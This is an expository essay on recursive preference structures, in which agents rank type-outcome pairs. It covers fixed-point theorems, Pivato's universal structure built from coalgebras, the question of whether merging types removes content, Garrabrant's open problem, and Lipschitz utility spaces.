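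γ(t) consists of an ideal type, γ₁(t), and an ideal outcome, γ₂(t). Suppose some type t* is its own ideal type, so that γ₁(t*) = t* and t* is a *fixed point* of γ₁. The pair of t* and its ideal outcome is then at distance 0 from t*'s ideal point, so t* ranks no other pair higher, which makes the pair recursively optimal. These structures have no other optima, because each type ranks its ideal point above every other pair.

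For example, let a type be someone's favourite amount of sugar in coffee, from 0 to 1 spoonful, and let the outcome be the amount she gets. Suppose γ(t) = (0.1 + t/2, t), and measure distance by adding the differences in type and in sugar. Someone whose favourite amount is 0.8 would like to be someone whose favourite is 0.5, but she still wants 0.8 in her own cup. The only solution of t = 0.1 + t/2 is t = 0.2, so the only optimum is to have 0.2 as one's favourite amount and to get it. If she could keep changing into her current ideal type, she would go from 0.8 to 0.5, then 0.35, then 0.275, and so on towards 0.2.

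By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous map from a closed ball to itself has a fixed point. The ball can have any finite dimension, so it could be an interval or a disc. The theorem also covers any space that we can continuously deform into a ball and back. If T is such a space, every ideal-point structure has an optimum.

Brouwer's theorem doesn't determine the number of optima or provide a way to reach one. If γ₁(t) = t, everyone is content with her type, and every type is part of an optimum. If γ₁(t) = 1 − t, the only fixed point is 0.5, but an agent who starts at 0.2 and keeps changing into her ideal type will alternate between 0.2 and 0.8.

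The theorem does not apply to a circle. Suppose a type is the time someone naturally wakes up, on a 24-hour clock, and everyone would like to wake an hour later. No type is its own ideal, so there is no optimum. If the possible times ran only from 6 to 10 a.m., and nobody's ideal was later than 10, the person who wakes at 10 would already wake at their ideal time.

Even on an interval, an optimum may not exist if the preferences don't come from ideal points. Suppose types run from 0 to 1, there is one outcome, and every agent wants to be as different from her current type as possible. The favourite of type 0.3 is 1, the favourite of type 0.6 is 0, and type 0.5 is indifferent between 0 and 1. These preferences are ideal-point preferences in reverse, so φ is still continuous. But the favourite jumps from 1 to 0 at type 0.5, and no type is its own favourite.

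### Smooth utilities and sudden changes of preference

A modeller might prefer to start with a utility function v(t; t′, x), which measures how good an agent of type t thinks it is to be type t′ with outcome x. If v is continuous, each type has a continuous preference, but φ may still be discontinuous across types.

Suppose there is one outcome, a type is a level of ambition from 0 to 1, and v(t; t′) = t × t′. An agent with any ambition prefers more ambition to less, and an agent with none is indifferent between all levels. As the agent's own level t falls towards 0, the utility function flattens, but the preference stays the same until t reaches 0, when every strict preference becomes indifference. The Hausdorff distance between the preference when t is positive and the preference when t is 0 is ½. Schenone's distinction between small changes in utility and small changes in preference therefore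 matters here too.

Pivato adds a condition that prevents such jumps. Take any type s and any pair (t′, x), and let r be the utility v(s; t′, x). Every type close enough to s must assign the same utility r to some pair near (t′, x), and this pair must vary continuously with the type. If v is continuously differentiable, the implicit function theorem guarantees this at any interior point where v has a nonzero derivative with respect to t′ or x. The ambition example fails the condition at s = 0, because an agent with no ambition assigns utility 0 to t′ = 1, while an agent with some ambition assigns utility 0 only to t′ = 0.

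Pivato calls the condition "somewhat restrictive". If the type space T is connected, all types must have the same highest utility and the same lowest utility. Suppose the best pair for type s has utility 10. Every type near s must also have a pair with utility 10, so its highest utility is at least 10. The highest utility therefore never falls when we move a short distance from any type. A continuous function on a connected space can behave like this only if it is constant. The same argument applies to the lowest utility.

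This is less restrictive than it seems, because only the order of the numbers matters. If v(t; t′) = (1 + t) × t′, every agent has the same preference, so φ is continuous, but the condition fails because the highest utility, 1 + t, varies. Dividing by 1 + t solves the problem. As long as no type is indifferent between all pairs, we can rescale every type's utilities to run from 0 to 1. Rescaling doesn't always make the condition hold, because a utility function may have a second, lower peak whose height changes with the type.

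A simpler condition also makes φ continuous, although it rules out total indifference. If two different pairs tie, an arbitrarily small change to them must be able to make either one better. Because v is continuous, nearby types share these strict comparisons, so a tie can't appear suddenly.

### A type for every preference

Pivato calls a preference *realizable* if some type has it. His slides include a structure with four types and three outcomes. An agent could rank its 12 type-outcome pairs in 479,001,600 ways, even without ties or gaps, but only four of these rankings are realizable.

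A structure is *fully autonomous* if every local continuous strict partial order over T × X belongs to at least one type, and *perfectly autonomous* if each belongs to exactly one. By the counting argument, a structure with a finite type space can be neither, except in the trivial case of one type and one outcome.

An infinite type space that works is *Cantor space*, whose points are the endless sequences of 0s and 1s. Two sequences are close if they agree for many digits before they first differ. Pivato proves that if X is compact and metrizable, there is a fully autonomous structure with Cantor space as T. The proof has three steps:

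1. Cantor space is compact and metrizable, so T × X is too.
2. The space of preferences over T × X is then also compact and metrizable.
3. Every nonempty compact metrizable space is the image of Cantor space under some continuous map, so we can use such a map as φ.

For the numbers from 0 to 1, we can carry out the third step by reading each sequence as binary digits, so that 1000… becomes ½ and 0100… becomes ¼. For other spaces, we can divide the space into finitely many small closed pieces, divide each piece into smaller ones, and so on. The digits then record which pieces a point is in.

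The counting argument does not rule this out, because it requires that for every set S of types, some type ranks the members of S above all other types. In Cantor space, such a ranking is continuous only if the first n digits, for some fixed n, determine whether a type belongs to S. The set of sequences that begin with 01 meets this condition, but the set of sequences that contain at least one 1 does not, because members such as 0001000… can share any number of initial digits with 0000…, which is outside the set. Only countably many sets meet the condition, while Cantor space has uncountably many points.

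In his slides, Pivato first gives a version of this theorem for complete preferences. In this version T cannot be compact, because it maps continuously onto the space of complete preferences, which is not compact. Pivato also thinks an agent should be able to have incomplete preferences, because she may find some options incommensurable.

Full autonomy allows several types to have the same preference. In binary, for example, the digit sequences 1000… and 0111… both represent ½. If φ assigns two types the same preference, agents of those types behave identically, but someone could still prefer being one to being the other. Pivato considers this undesirable in some contexts, and perfect autonomy rules it out.

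Pivato's first perfectly autonomous structure uses Cantor space for both T and X. An outcome could be a life described by an infinite sequence of answers to yes-or-no questions. We can combine a type and an outcome into a single sequence by alternating their digits, so that 0101… and 0011… become 00100111…. This makes T × X another copy of Cantor space. Pivato has shown that the preferences over Cantor space also form a Cantor space, so we can match types with preferences one to one, continuously in both directions.

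Pivato calls the special outcome space an obvious limitation of this result, but the same proof works for finitely many outcomes, because a disjoint union of finitely many Cantor spaces is also a Cantor space. His universal structure provides perfect autonomy for every compact Hausdorff space of outcomes.

If there are at least two outcomes, but only finitely many, a fully autonomous type space T cannot be connected. Suppose the outcomes are coffee and tea. Some preferences cover only situations with coffee, and no small change can add a situation with tea, so these preferences form a separate piece of the space of preferences. A continuous map from a connected T would have to stay entirely inside or entirely outside this piece. T therefore cannot be an interval or a ball, and Brouwer's theorem cannot guarantee an optimum.

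A fully autonomous structure still has optima, though not very appealing ones. One of its types must have the preference that ranks all pairs equally. An agent of this type prefers nothing to what she has, so her type is recursively optimal with every outcome. For example, a smoker who could adopt any preference could end her conflict by becoming indifferent to everything.

### Whether a wider range means more autonomy

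Pivato holds that an agent's autonomy is proportional to the diversity of the preferences that φ makes available to her. This diversity matters because an agent who could choose only between the violinist and the cellist, who both want a place in the orchestra, would have no say over which outcome she wants.

But a full range can be very small. With one type and one outcome, only one preference is possible, so the structure is perfectly autonomous even though the agent has nothing to choose.

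A wider range can also leave her without a stable choice. If she can only be a violinist without a place, that is recursively optimal by default. Adding the cellist doubles the number of available preferences but leaves no recursive optimum.

The model also doesn't represent how hard changing from one type to another is, or whether the agent controls the change. Suppose someone's preferences change at random every morning. Over the years she will have many preferences, none of which she chose. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, points out that values can change because of outside forces, from within or for no specific reason, and that theorists have hardly considered what such changes mean for autonomy. Counting the preferences a person might have does not distinguish between these kinds of change.

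Like the hierarchical model, the recursive model leaves out how an agent came to have her present preferences. *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011) discusses people who unconsciously adjust their preferences to the options they have. For example, after a conservatory rejects her, a student might decide that she never liked music. The article argues that this undermines her autonomy because the influence is covert (she is necessarily unaware of it), so she has not decided on the preference for herself. A student who lost interest in music after careful thought could have the same type and the same range of available preferences as she does.

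A fully autonomous structure could represent this difference by giving the two students separate types with the same preference. A perfectly autonomous structure can't, because it has only one type for each preference. The duplicate types that Pivato wants to remove may therefore be useful for describing autonomy.

Accounts like Frankfurt's, which *Disputing Autonomy* calls structural theories of autonomy, only partly support measuring autonomy by range. The willing addict's will would be free only if a wider range of desires could move him to act. But Frankfurt holds that he still takes the drug freely because he endorses his craving, which he could do even if he had no alternative. Recursive optimality is closer to this idea of endorsement, since it depends on whether an agent would rather be someone else, regardless of how many other people she could have been.

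## The universal recursive preference structure

Cantor space gives many different fully autonomous structures, because we can map its points onto the possible preferences in many ways. Pivato therefore looks for a single structure that can represent all the others. He calls an agent with such a structure "truly autonomous", because she could adopt any possible preference and also mimic an agent with any other recursive preference structure. How much autonomy this gives her depends on what counts as mimicking, which he defines using category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them.

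### Maps that preserve structure

A flashing lamp is a simpler example of something we describe in terms of itself. Each state of the lamp is either on (1) or off (0), and leads to a next state. If T is the set of states, the lamp is a map from T to {0, 1} × T that gives each state its digit and its next state.

The rule that turns a set of states T into {0, 1} × T is a functor, because it also turns a map between two sets of states into a map between the corresponding sets of pairs. The new map applies the original map to the state and keeps the digit the same. A *coalgebra* for a functor F is a space T with a map from T to F(T), so every lamp is a coalgebra for this functor.

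Suppose one lamp alternates between two states, on and off, and another cycles through four states (on, off, on, off). We can map both of the second lamp's on states to the first lamp's on state, and both of its off states to the first lamp's off state. This map is *structure-preserving*, because applying it before or after moving to the next state gives the same result.

A coalgebra is *terminal* if every coalgebra for the same functor has exactly one structure-preserving map into it. For lamps, the terminal coalgebra is the set of all endless sequences of 0s and 1s. A sequence shows its first digit, and its next state is the rest of the sequence. Each state of a lamp maps to the sequence the lamp flashes from that state on, so both "on" states of the four-state lamp map to 1010…. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-wellfounded Set Theory* (2008) uses similar sequences, called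 streams, to introduce circular objects.

The functor for preferences maps a type space T to P(T × X), the space of all local continuous strict partial orders over type-outcome pairs. A recursive preference structure assigns each type one of these orders, so it is a coalgebra for this functor. A continuous map ψ from one type space to another preserves structure if, for every type t, the preference of ψ(t) is the forward image of t's preference, which is the order we get by replacing every type in t's preference with its image under ψ.

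In the example of the violinist and the cellist who both want a place in an orchestra, the map that swaps the two types preserves structure. The violinist's ranking, from best to worst, was violinist with a place, cellist with a place, cellist without a place, violinist without a place. Swapping "violinist" and "cellist" throughout turns this into the cellist's ranking, and the same swap turns the cellist's ranking into the violinist's.

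### The theorem

A recursive preference structure over an outcome space X is *universal* if every recursive preference structure over X has exactly one structure-preserving map into it. Marcus Pivato proves that a universal structure exists whenever X is compact and Hausdorff, and that its type space is also compact and Hausdorff. He was still presenting the result as a working paper in September 2025.

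The universal structure is also unique up to relabelling. This follows from a general result by Joachim Lambek, which holds for the terminal coalgebra of any functor. If there were two universal structures, each would have a structure-preserving map into the other. Following one map and then the other would give a structure-preserving map from a universal structure to itself. The only such map is the identity, which leaves everything in place, so the two maps undo each other.

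The other property is that each preference over type-outcome pairs belongs to exactly one type. Let (T, φ) be terminal for a functor F. The space F(T) is also a coalgebra, with F(φ) as its map, so it has a unique structure-preserving map ψ into T. The proof then has two steps:

1. Doing φ and then ψ takes T to itself and preserves structure, so it leaves everything in place.
2. Because ψ preserves structure, doing ψ and then φ is the same as doing F(φ) and then F(ψ). A functor respects composition, so this is F applied to the map in step 1, which also leaves everything in place.

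So φ matches the points of T one to one with those of F(T). For preferences, this makes the universal structure perfectly autonomous. Unlike the earlier example, the universal structure doesn't require the outcomes to form a Cantor space.

The converse is false. In the earlier example, T and X were both Cantor spaces, and we could match types with preferences in many ways. We can choose two types, u and v, and match each with the preference that covers only the pairs containing that type and leaves them all unranked. Another structure has just one type, which leaves every outcome unranked. We can map this type to u or to v, and both maps preserve structure, so the perfectly autonomous structure is not universal.

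### Building it from one type

The universal type space has to satisfy T = P(T × X), up to relabelling. The empty space is a solution, because if there are no types, there are no pairs to cover and so no preferences. This solution is useless, so we can't take the smallest fixed point here, although we could for procedures made of actions and checks.

Pivato instead starts with a space T₀ that contains a single type and repeatedly applies the functor:

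T₁ = P(T₀ × X), T₂ = P(T₁ × X), T₃ = P(T₂ × X), …

We can think of the single type as standing for all the types we haven't yet told apart. T₁ is then the space of ordinary preferences over outcomes. A member of T₂ ranks pairs made up of an ordinary preference and an outcome, as in the Scott and Bob example. A member of T₃ ranks pairs made up of a T₂ type and an outcome.

Each stage also has a map back to the one before. The map from T₂ to T₁ takes the forward image on outcomes, so it keeps only what the ranking implies about outcomes. The map from T₃ to T₂ replaces each T₂ type in a ranking with its T₁ type, and so on. Since each type determines its earlier stages, the third stage can rank pairs, whereas the hierarchical model needed triples.

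The *limit* of the chain T₀ ← T₁ ← T₂ ← … is the space of all infinite sequences (t₀, t₁, t₂, …) in which each entry maps back to the one before it. For the lamp, the nth stage records the first n flashes, the map back drops the last flash, and the limit is the space of infinite sequences of flashes. For preferences, the limit is the universal type space.

With two outcomes, a and b, T₁ has five members. T₂ therefore contains the local strict partial orders on 5 × 2 = 10 pairs. To count them, we choose which k pairs the order covers and multiply by the number of strict partial orders on k points. OEIS's *A001035*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, lists these numbers as 1, 3, 19, 219, 4,231 and so on, up to 6,611,065,248,783 for ten points. The total is about 7.1 × 10¹², and we can divide it according to the T₁ types to which the orders map:

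| T₁ type | Number of T₂ types that map to it |
|---|---|
| Covers only a | 5,551 |
| Covers only b | 5,551 |
| a ≻ b | 30,813,601 |
| b ≻ a | 30,813,601 |
| Covers both, neither ranked above the other | 7,076,305,590,181 |
| Total | 7,076,367,228,485 |

There are 5,551 local orders on the five pairs that contain a, and the same number on the five pairs that contain b. To get a T₂ type that maps to a ≻ b, we put any local order on the a pairs above any local order on the b pairs, so there are 5,551² such types.

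More than 99.999 per cent of the T₂ types belong in the fifth row. An agent of such a type may care a great deal whether she gets a or b, but her preference between them depends on which type she is, or is too weak to override her preferences about types. The ranking in the Scott and Bob example also belongs in this row.

The third stage, T₃, is far larger. If we divide an even number n of points into a top half and a bottom half, any set of top-bottom pairs is a strict partial order, so there are at least 2^(n²/4) such orders. T₂ × X has about 14 trillion points, so the size of T₃ has more than 10²⁵ digits.

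With one outcome, by contrast, every stage has just one type, and so does the limit.

### Where the proof uses limits

To show that the limit T∞ solves the equation, we compare it with P(T∞ × X). Applying the functor to every stage of the chain turns T₀, T₁, T₂, … into T₁, T₂, T₃, …. The new chain also has limit T∞, because it only drops the first stage, and t₁ already determines t₀.

The proof still requires the functor to *preserve limits*, so that applying it to T∞ gives the same space as applying it to each stage and then taking the limit. Pairing types with outcomes clearly preserves limits. P does too, by a theorem in Pivato's companion paper on spaces of preferences, and this is where continuity matters.

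Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, and an agent ranks (t, x) above (s, y), where t and s are infinite lists. Lists are close if they agree for many stages. Because her preference is continuous, she also ranks every pair close to (t, x) above every pair close to (s, y). Her preference at some finite stage therefore ranks x with the first entries of t above y with the first entries of s. Every comparison appears at some finite stage, so the finite-stage preferences together determine her preference. Conversely, any sequence of finite-stage preferences that fit together comes from a continuous preference over the limit. This preference ranks one pair above another exactly when some finite-stage preference does.

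Without continuity, the finite stages might not capture a preference. Suppose an agent wants to be exactly type t and considers all other types equally bad. At every finite stage, t shares its description with other types, which she doesn't rank above anything. Her forward images are therefore the same as those of an agent who ranks no type above another. Continuity rules out this preference, just as it rules out wanting exactly one gram of sugar and considering all other amounts equally bad.

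Finally, Pivato shows that the solution is universal, using a theorem that Jiří Adámek published in 1974. We describe the types of any given structure in stages. At stage 0, every type has the same description. To get a type's description at stage n + 1, we take its preference, replace each type in it with that type's description at stage n, and take the forward image. The infinite sequence of a type's descriptions is a point of T∞, and we map the type to that point. This is the only structure-preserving map, because any such map must respect these descriptions at every stage.

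### What the type space looks like

Pivato notes that the universal type space has no simple description in general, but he identifies some of its properties:

| Outcomes | Universal type space |
|---|---|
| Finitely many, but at least two | A Cantor space |
| A Cantor space | A Cantor space |
| Compact, metrizable and connected | Compact, metrizable and connected |

In the finite case, every stage is finite, and every type extends to at least two types at the next stage. The table of T₂ types shows this for two outcomes, where the smallest number is 5,551. So if we fix any finite number of entries in an infinite list, we can continue it in more than one way, which means no type is isolated. A compact metrizable space with no isolated points and no connected pieces larger than a point is a Cantor space.

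If the set of outcomes X is the amounts of sugar from 0 to 1 spoonful, the universal type space T is connected but much larger than an interval. For any space Z, P(Z) contains a copy of Z, because each point z has a preference that covers only z. T therefore contains a copy of T × X. The T in this copy contains another T × X, so T also contains T × X × X, and repeating this step shows that T contains cubes of every finite dimension.

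The universal structure also contains a type for the ordinary agent of economics, who ranks outcomes and has no preferences about types. We can describe her as a structure with one type. The unique map into the universal structure sends this type to one whose preference covers only pairs containing itself, and ranks those pairs as she ranks their outcomes.

### When two types become one

The map into the universal structure can send different types to the same type. Swapping the violinist and the cellist preserves structure, so swapping them and then applying the map gives a structure-preserving map into the universal structure. Only one such map exists, so the violinist and the cellist must map to the same type.

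They rank both situations with a place above both situations without one. Their merged type therefore prefers a place to no place and covers only itself, so it is the type of an ordinary job-seeker.

Now suppose the two musicians are envious. Each wants a place above all, but would rather be the other, with or without one:

| Rank | Envious violinist | Envious cellist |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | Cellist with a place | Violinist with a place |
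| 2nd | Violinist with a place | Cellist with a place |
| 3rd | Cellist without a place | Violinist without a place |
| 4th | Violinist without a place | Cellist without a place |

These rankings also mirror each other, so the two types merge. The result is the same job-seeker as before. But the two structures have different recursive optima:

| Structure | Recursive optima before merging | After merging |
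|---|---|---|
| Each prefers being herself | Violinist with a place, cellist with a place | Job-seeker with a place |
| Each prefers being the other | None | Job-seeker with a place |

Pivato proves that structure-preserving maps preserve recursive optima. Suppose (t, x) is optimal, but some pair in the forward image beats the image of (t, x). By the definition of a forward image, every covered pair that maps to the winner would have to beat every covered pair that maps to the loser. This is impossible because (t, x) maps to the loser, and nothing beats (t, x) according to t's preference.

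But the maps don't *reflect* optima. An optimum in the universal structure may come from a structure that has none, as with the envious musicians. To know whether the musicians can settle on an instrument, we have to look at their original rankings. This problem arises only when a map merges types. A map that keeps all the types distinct just relabels each ranking, so each optimum in the image comes from an optimum in the original structure.

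### Which types stay apart

Pivato gives a condition that prevents all this merging from making the map trivial. For each type t, let ≫ₜ be the forward image of its preference on outcomes, which keeps only the preferences about outcomes strong enough to override any preference about types. If ≫ₛ and ≫ₜ differ, then s and t map to different types.

For example, suppose the two outcomes are a concert career and a teaching career. The violinist prefers the concert career and the cellist prefers the teaching career, regardless of which musician they would be, but each would still rather be the other. They now have different preferences about outcomes, so they remain distinct in the universal structure. Their images have no recursive optimum either.

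The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since it checks only the first stage. Consider four types, each of which covers every pair:

- The coffee lover ranks every pair with coffee above every pair with tea.
- The tea lover does the reverse.
- The coffee snob ranks being a coffee lover above being a tea lover, whatever is in the cup.
- The tea snob does the reverse.

Neither snob ranks anything else, so neither snob's ≫ relation ranks coffee above tea or tea above coffee. At stage 1, we can distinguish the two lovers from each other and from the snobs, but not the snobs from each other. At stage 2, we can tell the snobs apart because they rank the two lovers differently. With finitely many types, we can continue until a stage separates no more types, and any types that still share a description merge.

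Two types stay distinct only if some chain of differences eventually leads to a difference about outcomes. If there is only one outcome, no such difference is possible, so all types merge. None of the people who wanted to wake up an hour later than they naturally do was content, but the universal structure maps them all to a single type that is content.

### Redundancy or content?

Pivato describes merging as a way to eliminate redundancy. This is plausible for the musicians who prefer being themselves, because if we erased the names from their rankings, we could not tell which was the violinist's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Non-wellfounded Set Theory* describes the same principle for terminal coalgebras in general, which under suitable conditions identify points that behave the same way.

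Set theorists make a similar choice when they allow sets to contain themselves. The logician Peter Aczel popularised an axiom under which every diagram of points and arrows describes exactly one system of sets, where each point stands for a set and its arrows lead to that set's members. A point whose only arrow leads to itself stands for a set Ω whose only member is Ω. If two points have arrows only to each other, each stands for a set whose only member is the other set. Letting both sets be Ω fits this description, and the axiom allows only one solution, so both sets are Ω.

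Other choices are also consistent. In *Terminal Coalgebras and Non-wellfounded Sets in Homotopy Type Theory*, Gylterud, Stenholm and Veltri (2020) use a terminal coalgebra theorem to construct a model of Aczel's axiom, and they construct another model for an alternative axiom by Dana Scott. If the members of a set x are Ω and x itself, then x must be Ω under Aczel's axiom but can be a different set with two members under Scott's. Scott's axiom still makes two sets equal if they contain only each other, so it does not distinguish mirror images either.

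I think the envious musicians show that merging can also remove content. One pair of musicians likes being who they are and the other pair doesn't, but all four become the same job-seeker. The pairs differ in how each musician ranks her own type against the other, and the functor records how a type ranks all the types but not which one is the agent's own.

Mapping types to the universal structure can lose even more information when the types share the same preference. Suppose Scott and Bob both accept the ranking from the whisky example, which puts Scott with scotch first. Because they rank all the pairs the same way, the universal structure maps them to one type. That type ranks neither drink above the other and is recursively optimal with either drink, although the only optimum in the original structure is Scott with scotch.

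Pivato calls types with the same preference "behaviourally indistinguishable", which they are when they choose from the same type-outcome pairs. But if Scott must remain Scott and Bob must remain Bob, Scott will choose scotch and Bob will choose bourbon. They choose differently because their situations differ, and the merged type can't represent either choice.

This problem could affect a whole society. John Harsanyi argued that, once we account for everything that shapes people's tastes, they would all have the same preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in a different situation. If he was right, every type in a model of that society would have the same preference, and the universal structure would merge them all, however much their tastes differed.

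A modeller who wants to keep the types apart could add detail to the outcomes, such as which instrument someone plays. Pivato proves that if one outcome space maps continuously onto another, the universal type space of the first maps continuously onto that of the second. So a more detailed description of the outcomes can still represent every type that a coarser one could. But the added detail separates the musicians only if their preferences involving it differ.

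A more direct solution is to add labels to the types. If L is a finite set of labels, such as "violinist" and "cellist", we can replace P(T × X) with L × P(T × X). The new functor also preserves limits, so the same proof gives a universal structure for labelled types. This structure distinguishes the envious musicians from each other and from the contented ones, and Scott from Bob.

This structure is no longer perfectly autonomous, because each preference now belongs to multiple types, one for each label. The loss may be an advantage, because labels for how people acquired their preferences would distinguish the two students who lost interest in music for different reasons.

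## Universal spaces of utility functions and of sets of utility functions

The types in Pivato's model have preference orders, which rank outcomes but don't measure how strongly an agent prefers one to another. Economists who study risk usually want a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function instead. A modeller might therefore look for a type space in which every continuous utility function over types belongs to some type.

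Continuous utility functions are harder to fit into a compact space than continuous orders. For the student who cares only about passing an exam, the utility of a score is her chance of passing, which rises from 0 to 1 between the scores 1/2 − w and 1/2 + w. A score of 0.55 has utility 0.75 if w is 0.1, and utility 1 if w is 0.05. If we keep halving w, any two of the resulting functions differ by at least 1/4 at some score, so no subsequence converges if the distance between two functions is their largest difference at any score.

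The continuous utility functions over scores therefore don't form a compact space, and the same is true for every infinite compact metric space of outcomes. So no compact type space can map continuously onto all the continuous utility functions, just as none could map continuously onto all the complete preferences.

There are exactly as many continuous functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1] as there are numbers in [0, 1], so there are enough types to match each function with its own type. But the match would not be continuous, so agents of almost the same type could have completely different utilities.

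### Lawvere's theorem and an open problem

A type space that isn't compact might still work. Scott Garrabrant (2018), in *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, asks whether there is a topological space X with a continuous map from X *onto* the space of continuous functions from X to [0, 1]. In his original 2017 version of the problem, each agent sees another agent and chooses between two actions, and its policy gives the probability of the first action for every agent it might see. Garrabrant wants similar agents to have similar policies, and every continuous policy to belong to some agent. If we read the probabilities as utilities, such an X would be the type space the modeller was looking for.

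Cantor's argument seems to rule out such a space. William Lawvere's fixed-point theorem explains why it doesn't. Suppose f gives each member a of a set A a function f(a) from A to B, and every function from A to B is f(p) for some p. Then every function g from B to itself has a fixed point. To find it, consider the function that sends each a to g(f(a)(a)). By assumption, this function is f(p) for some p, so

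f(p)(a) = g(f(a)(a)) for every a.

Setting a = p gives f(p)(p) = g(f(p)(p)), so f(p)(p) is a fixed point of g.

By Cantor's argument, if B contains only "yes" and "no", the elements of A cannot represent every function from A to B, because the function that swaps "yes" and "no" has no fixed point. In Garrabrant's problem, however, all the functions must be continuous, and every continuous function from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. For example, a contrarian that gives each type 1 minus the utility that type gives itself must give itself 1/2, which is unusual but not contradictory. If utilities were points on a circle, Cantor's argument would apply again, because a rotation has no fixed point.

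Lawvere's theorem requires a map that reaches every function. According to the nLab entry *Lawvere's fixed point theorem*, the theorem can fail for an epimorphism. Between spaces like these, an epimorphism need only come arbitrarily close to every function, which is much easier to achieve. A countable list of piecewise linear functions comes arbitrarily close to every continuous utility function on [0, 1], so a modeller who accepts approximations needs only countably many utilities.

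Sam Eisenstat showed that the map cannot be a homeomorphism, which is a one-to-one correspondence that is continuous in both directions. If it were, the fixed point in Lawvere's proof would depend continuously on g. But suppose g adds a small number c to its input and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. The only fixed point is 1 when c is positive and 0 when c is negative, so the fixed point cannot vary continuously as c passes through 0. Pivato's universal structure matches types with orders by a homeomorphism, so it has no exact counterpart for continuous utilities.

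In the comments on Garrabrant's post, David Simmons proved that X cannot be a locally compact Polish space either. These spaces include the line, the plane and every compact metric space. His main idea is easiest to see when utility is a uniformly continuous function of the judging type and the judged type together. A single standard of precision then applies to the whole model. For example, knowing both types to within 0.0001 might always be enough to know the utility to within 0.01. Simmons constructs a uniformly continuous utility function that requires more precision than this standard, so no type in the model can have it.

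Rupert McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, claims that no space of any kind solves the problem, but the proof has a gap. McCallum tries to derive a contradiction in a restricted model of arithmetic where Brouwer's theorem fails. It can fail in such models in two or more dimensions, but in one dimension the intermediate value theorem still holds and provides a fixed point, so the contradiction doesn't arise. The preprint therefore leaves Garrabrant's question unsettled.

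Andrej Bauer and Hanson (2024), in *The Countable Reals*, answer a similar question positively by changing the logic. They construct a topos, a kind of alternative mathematical universe, rather than the ordinary topological space that Garrabrant asked for. In this topos, the whole numbers map onto all infinite sequences of numbers from 0 to 1. If the types were 0, 1, 2, and so on, every way of assigning utilities to them would belong to some type. The construction uses a sequence discovered by Joseph Miller. If a program can compute a number between 0 and 1 from this sequence, and gets the same number however the sequence is encoded, then that number is already in the sequence. Brouwer's theorem does follow from Lawvere's in this topos, but the law of excluded middle and the axiom of countable choice fail.

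### Limiting how fast utility can change

Arvanitis and colleagues avoid the problem by admitting fewer utility functions. They fix a number λ between 0 and 1 and require every utility function u to satisfy

|u(x) − u(y)| ≤ λ × (distance from x to y).

This is the *λ-Lipschitz condition*. All distances are at most 1, so if λ is 1/2, no two outcomes can differ in utility by more than 1/2. The agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, so the condition limits these rankings too. If coffee and water are at distance 1, moving 30 per cent of the probability from coffee to water changes her expected utility by at most 0.15.

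The student's utility function, which rises by 1 over a range of 2w, can be rescaled to meet the condition without changing her preference. With λ = 1/2, setting the value of passing to w instead of 1 is enough. As the marking becomes more precise, w shrinks and the rescaled function approaches 0 everywhere. The sequence now has a limit, but the limit represents total indifference, even though the student cares only about passing at every level of precision.

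Some utility functions don't qualify however they are rescaled. Economists often use √x as the utility of an amount of money x for someone who dislikes risk. Its slope grows without limit as x approaches 0. Between 0 and 0.0001, for example, it rises by 0.01, an average slope of 100. A Lipschitz function such as x/2 can rank sure amounts of money in the same way, but it would rank lotteries differently.

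Compactness requires limiting the range of the utilities as well as their slope. The working paper states only that they are bounded above by 1. The constant functions −1, −2, −3, … satisfy this bound and the Lipschitz condition but have no convergent subsequence, so the paper's claim of compactness is false as stated. The functions −1 and −3 are also a distance of 2 apart, although the paper allows distances of at most 1.

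Requiring utilities to lie between 0 and 1 solves both problems. The λ-Lipschitz functions on a compact metric space then form a compact space, by the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem. The other steps of the proof still work because they only substitute one outcome for another and never take a utility outside its range. The rest of this section uses the corrected version.

### Carrying utilities between spaces

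Pivato carries orders forward along maps, which is harder to do with utility functions. Suppose a map sends both coffee and tea to "hot drink", and an agent gives coffee utility 0.6 and tea 0.3. An order can leave "hot drink" unranked against juice, but a utility function must assign it a number, and neither 0.6 nor 0.3 is obviously right. Utilities are easier to carry backward, because if "hot drink" has utility 0.6, we can give 0.6 to both coffee and tea.

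Arvanitis and colleagues use *embedding-retraction pairs* to get a functor that goes forward. An embedding f maps a smaller space into a larger one, and a retraction g maps the larger space back, so that applying f and then g returns every point of the smaller space to itself. Neither map may increase distances.

For example, let the small menu contain coffee and water, and let the large menu add espresso. The embedding f keeps coffee and water as they are, while g sends espresso to coffee. Suppose espresso is 0.4 away from coffee and the other distances are 1:

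| | Coffee | Espresso | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| A utility function on the small menu | 0.6 | | 0.2 |
| The same function carried to the large menu | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Another utility function on the large menu | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| The second function carried back to the small menu | 0.6 | | 0.2 |

We use g to carry a utility to the large menu and f to carry one back. Using the retraction is a substantive assumption, because it gives the agent an opinion about espresso that she may never have had. Pivato's local orders could leave espresso out.

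### A fixed point by shrinking

Let F(T) be the space of λ-Lipschitz utility functions on T. The aim is to find a type space U that matches F(U), so that each type is a utility function over types, or more exactly over lotteries of types.

The Lipschitz condition makes each application of F less sensitive to the original outcomes. Suppose λ is 1/2 and coffee and water are at distance 1. Treating coffee as if it were water then changes any utility function by at most 1/2. A second-order utility function, which ranks these functions, also changes at a rate of at most 1/2, so its value changes by at most 1/4.

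| Round | What we compare | Largest change from treating coffee as water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drinks | 1 |
| 1 | Utilities of drinks | 1/2 |
| 2 | Utilities of first-order utility functions | 1/4 |
| 3 | Utilities of second-order utility functions | 1/8 |

After ten rounds the largest change is less than 0.001.

Banach's fixed-point theorem says that if a map from a complete metric space to itself multiplies every distance by at most some fixed number less than 1, it has exactly one fixed point, and repeating the map from any starting point converges to it. For example, the person who kept changing her favourite amount of sugar halved its distance from the fixed point, 0.2, with each change. In 1994, Jiří Adámek and Jan Reiterman published a version of the theorem for functors, with spaces in place of points.

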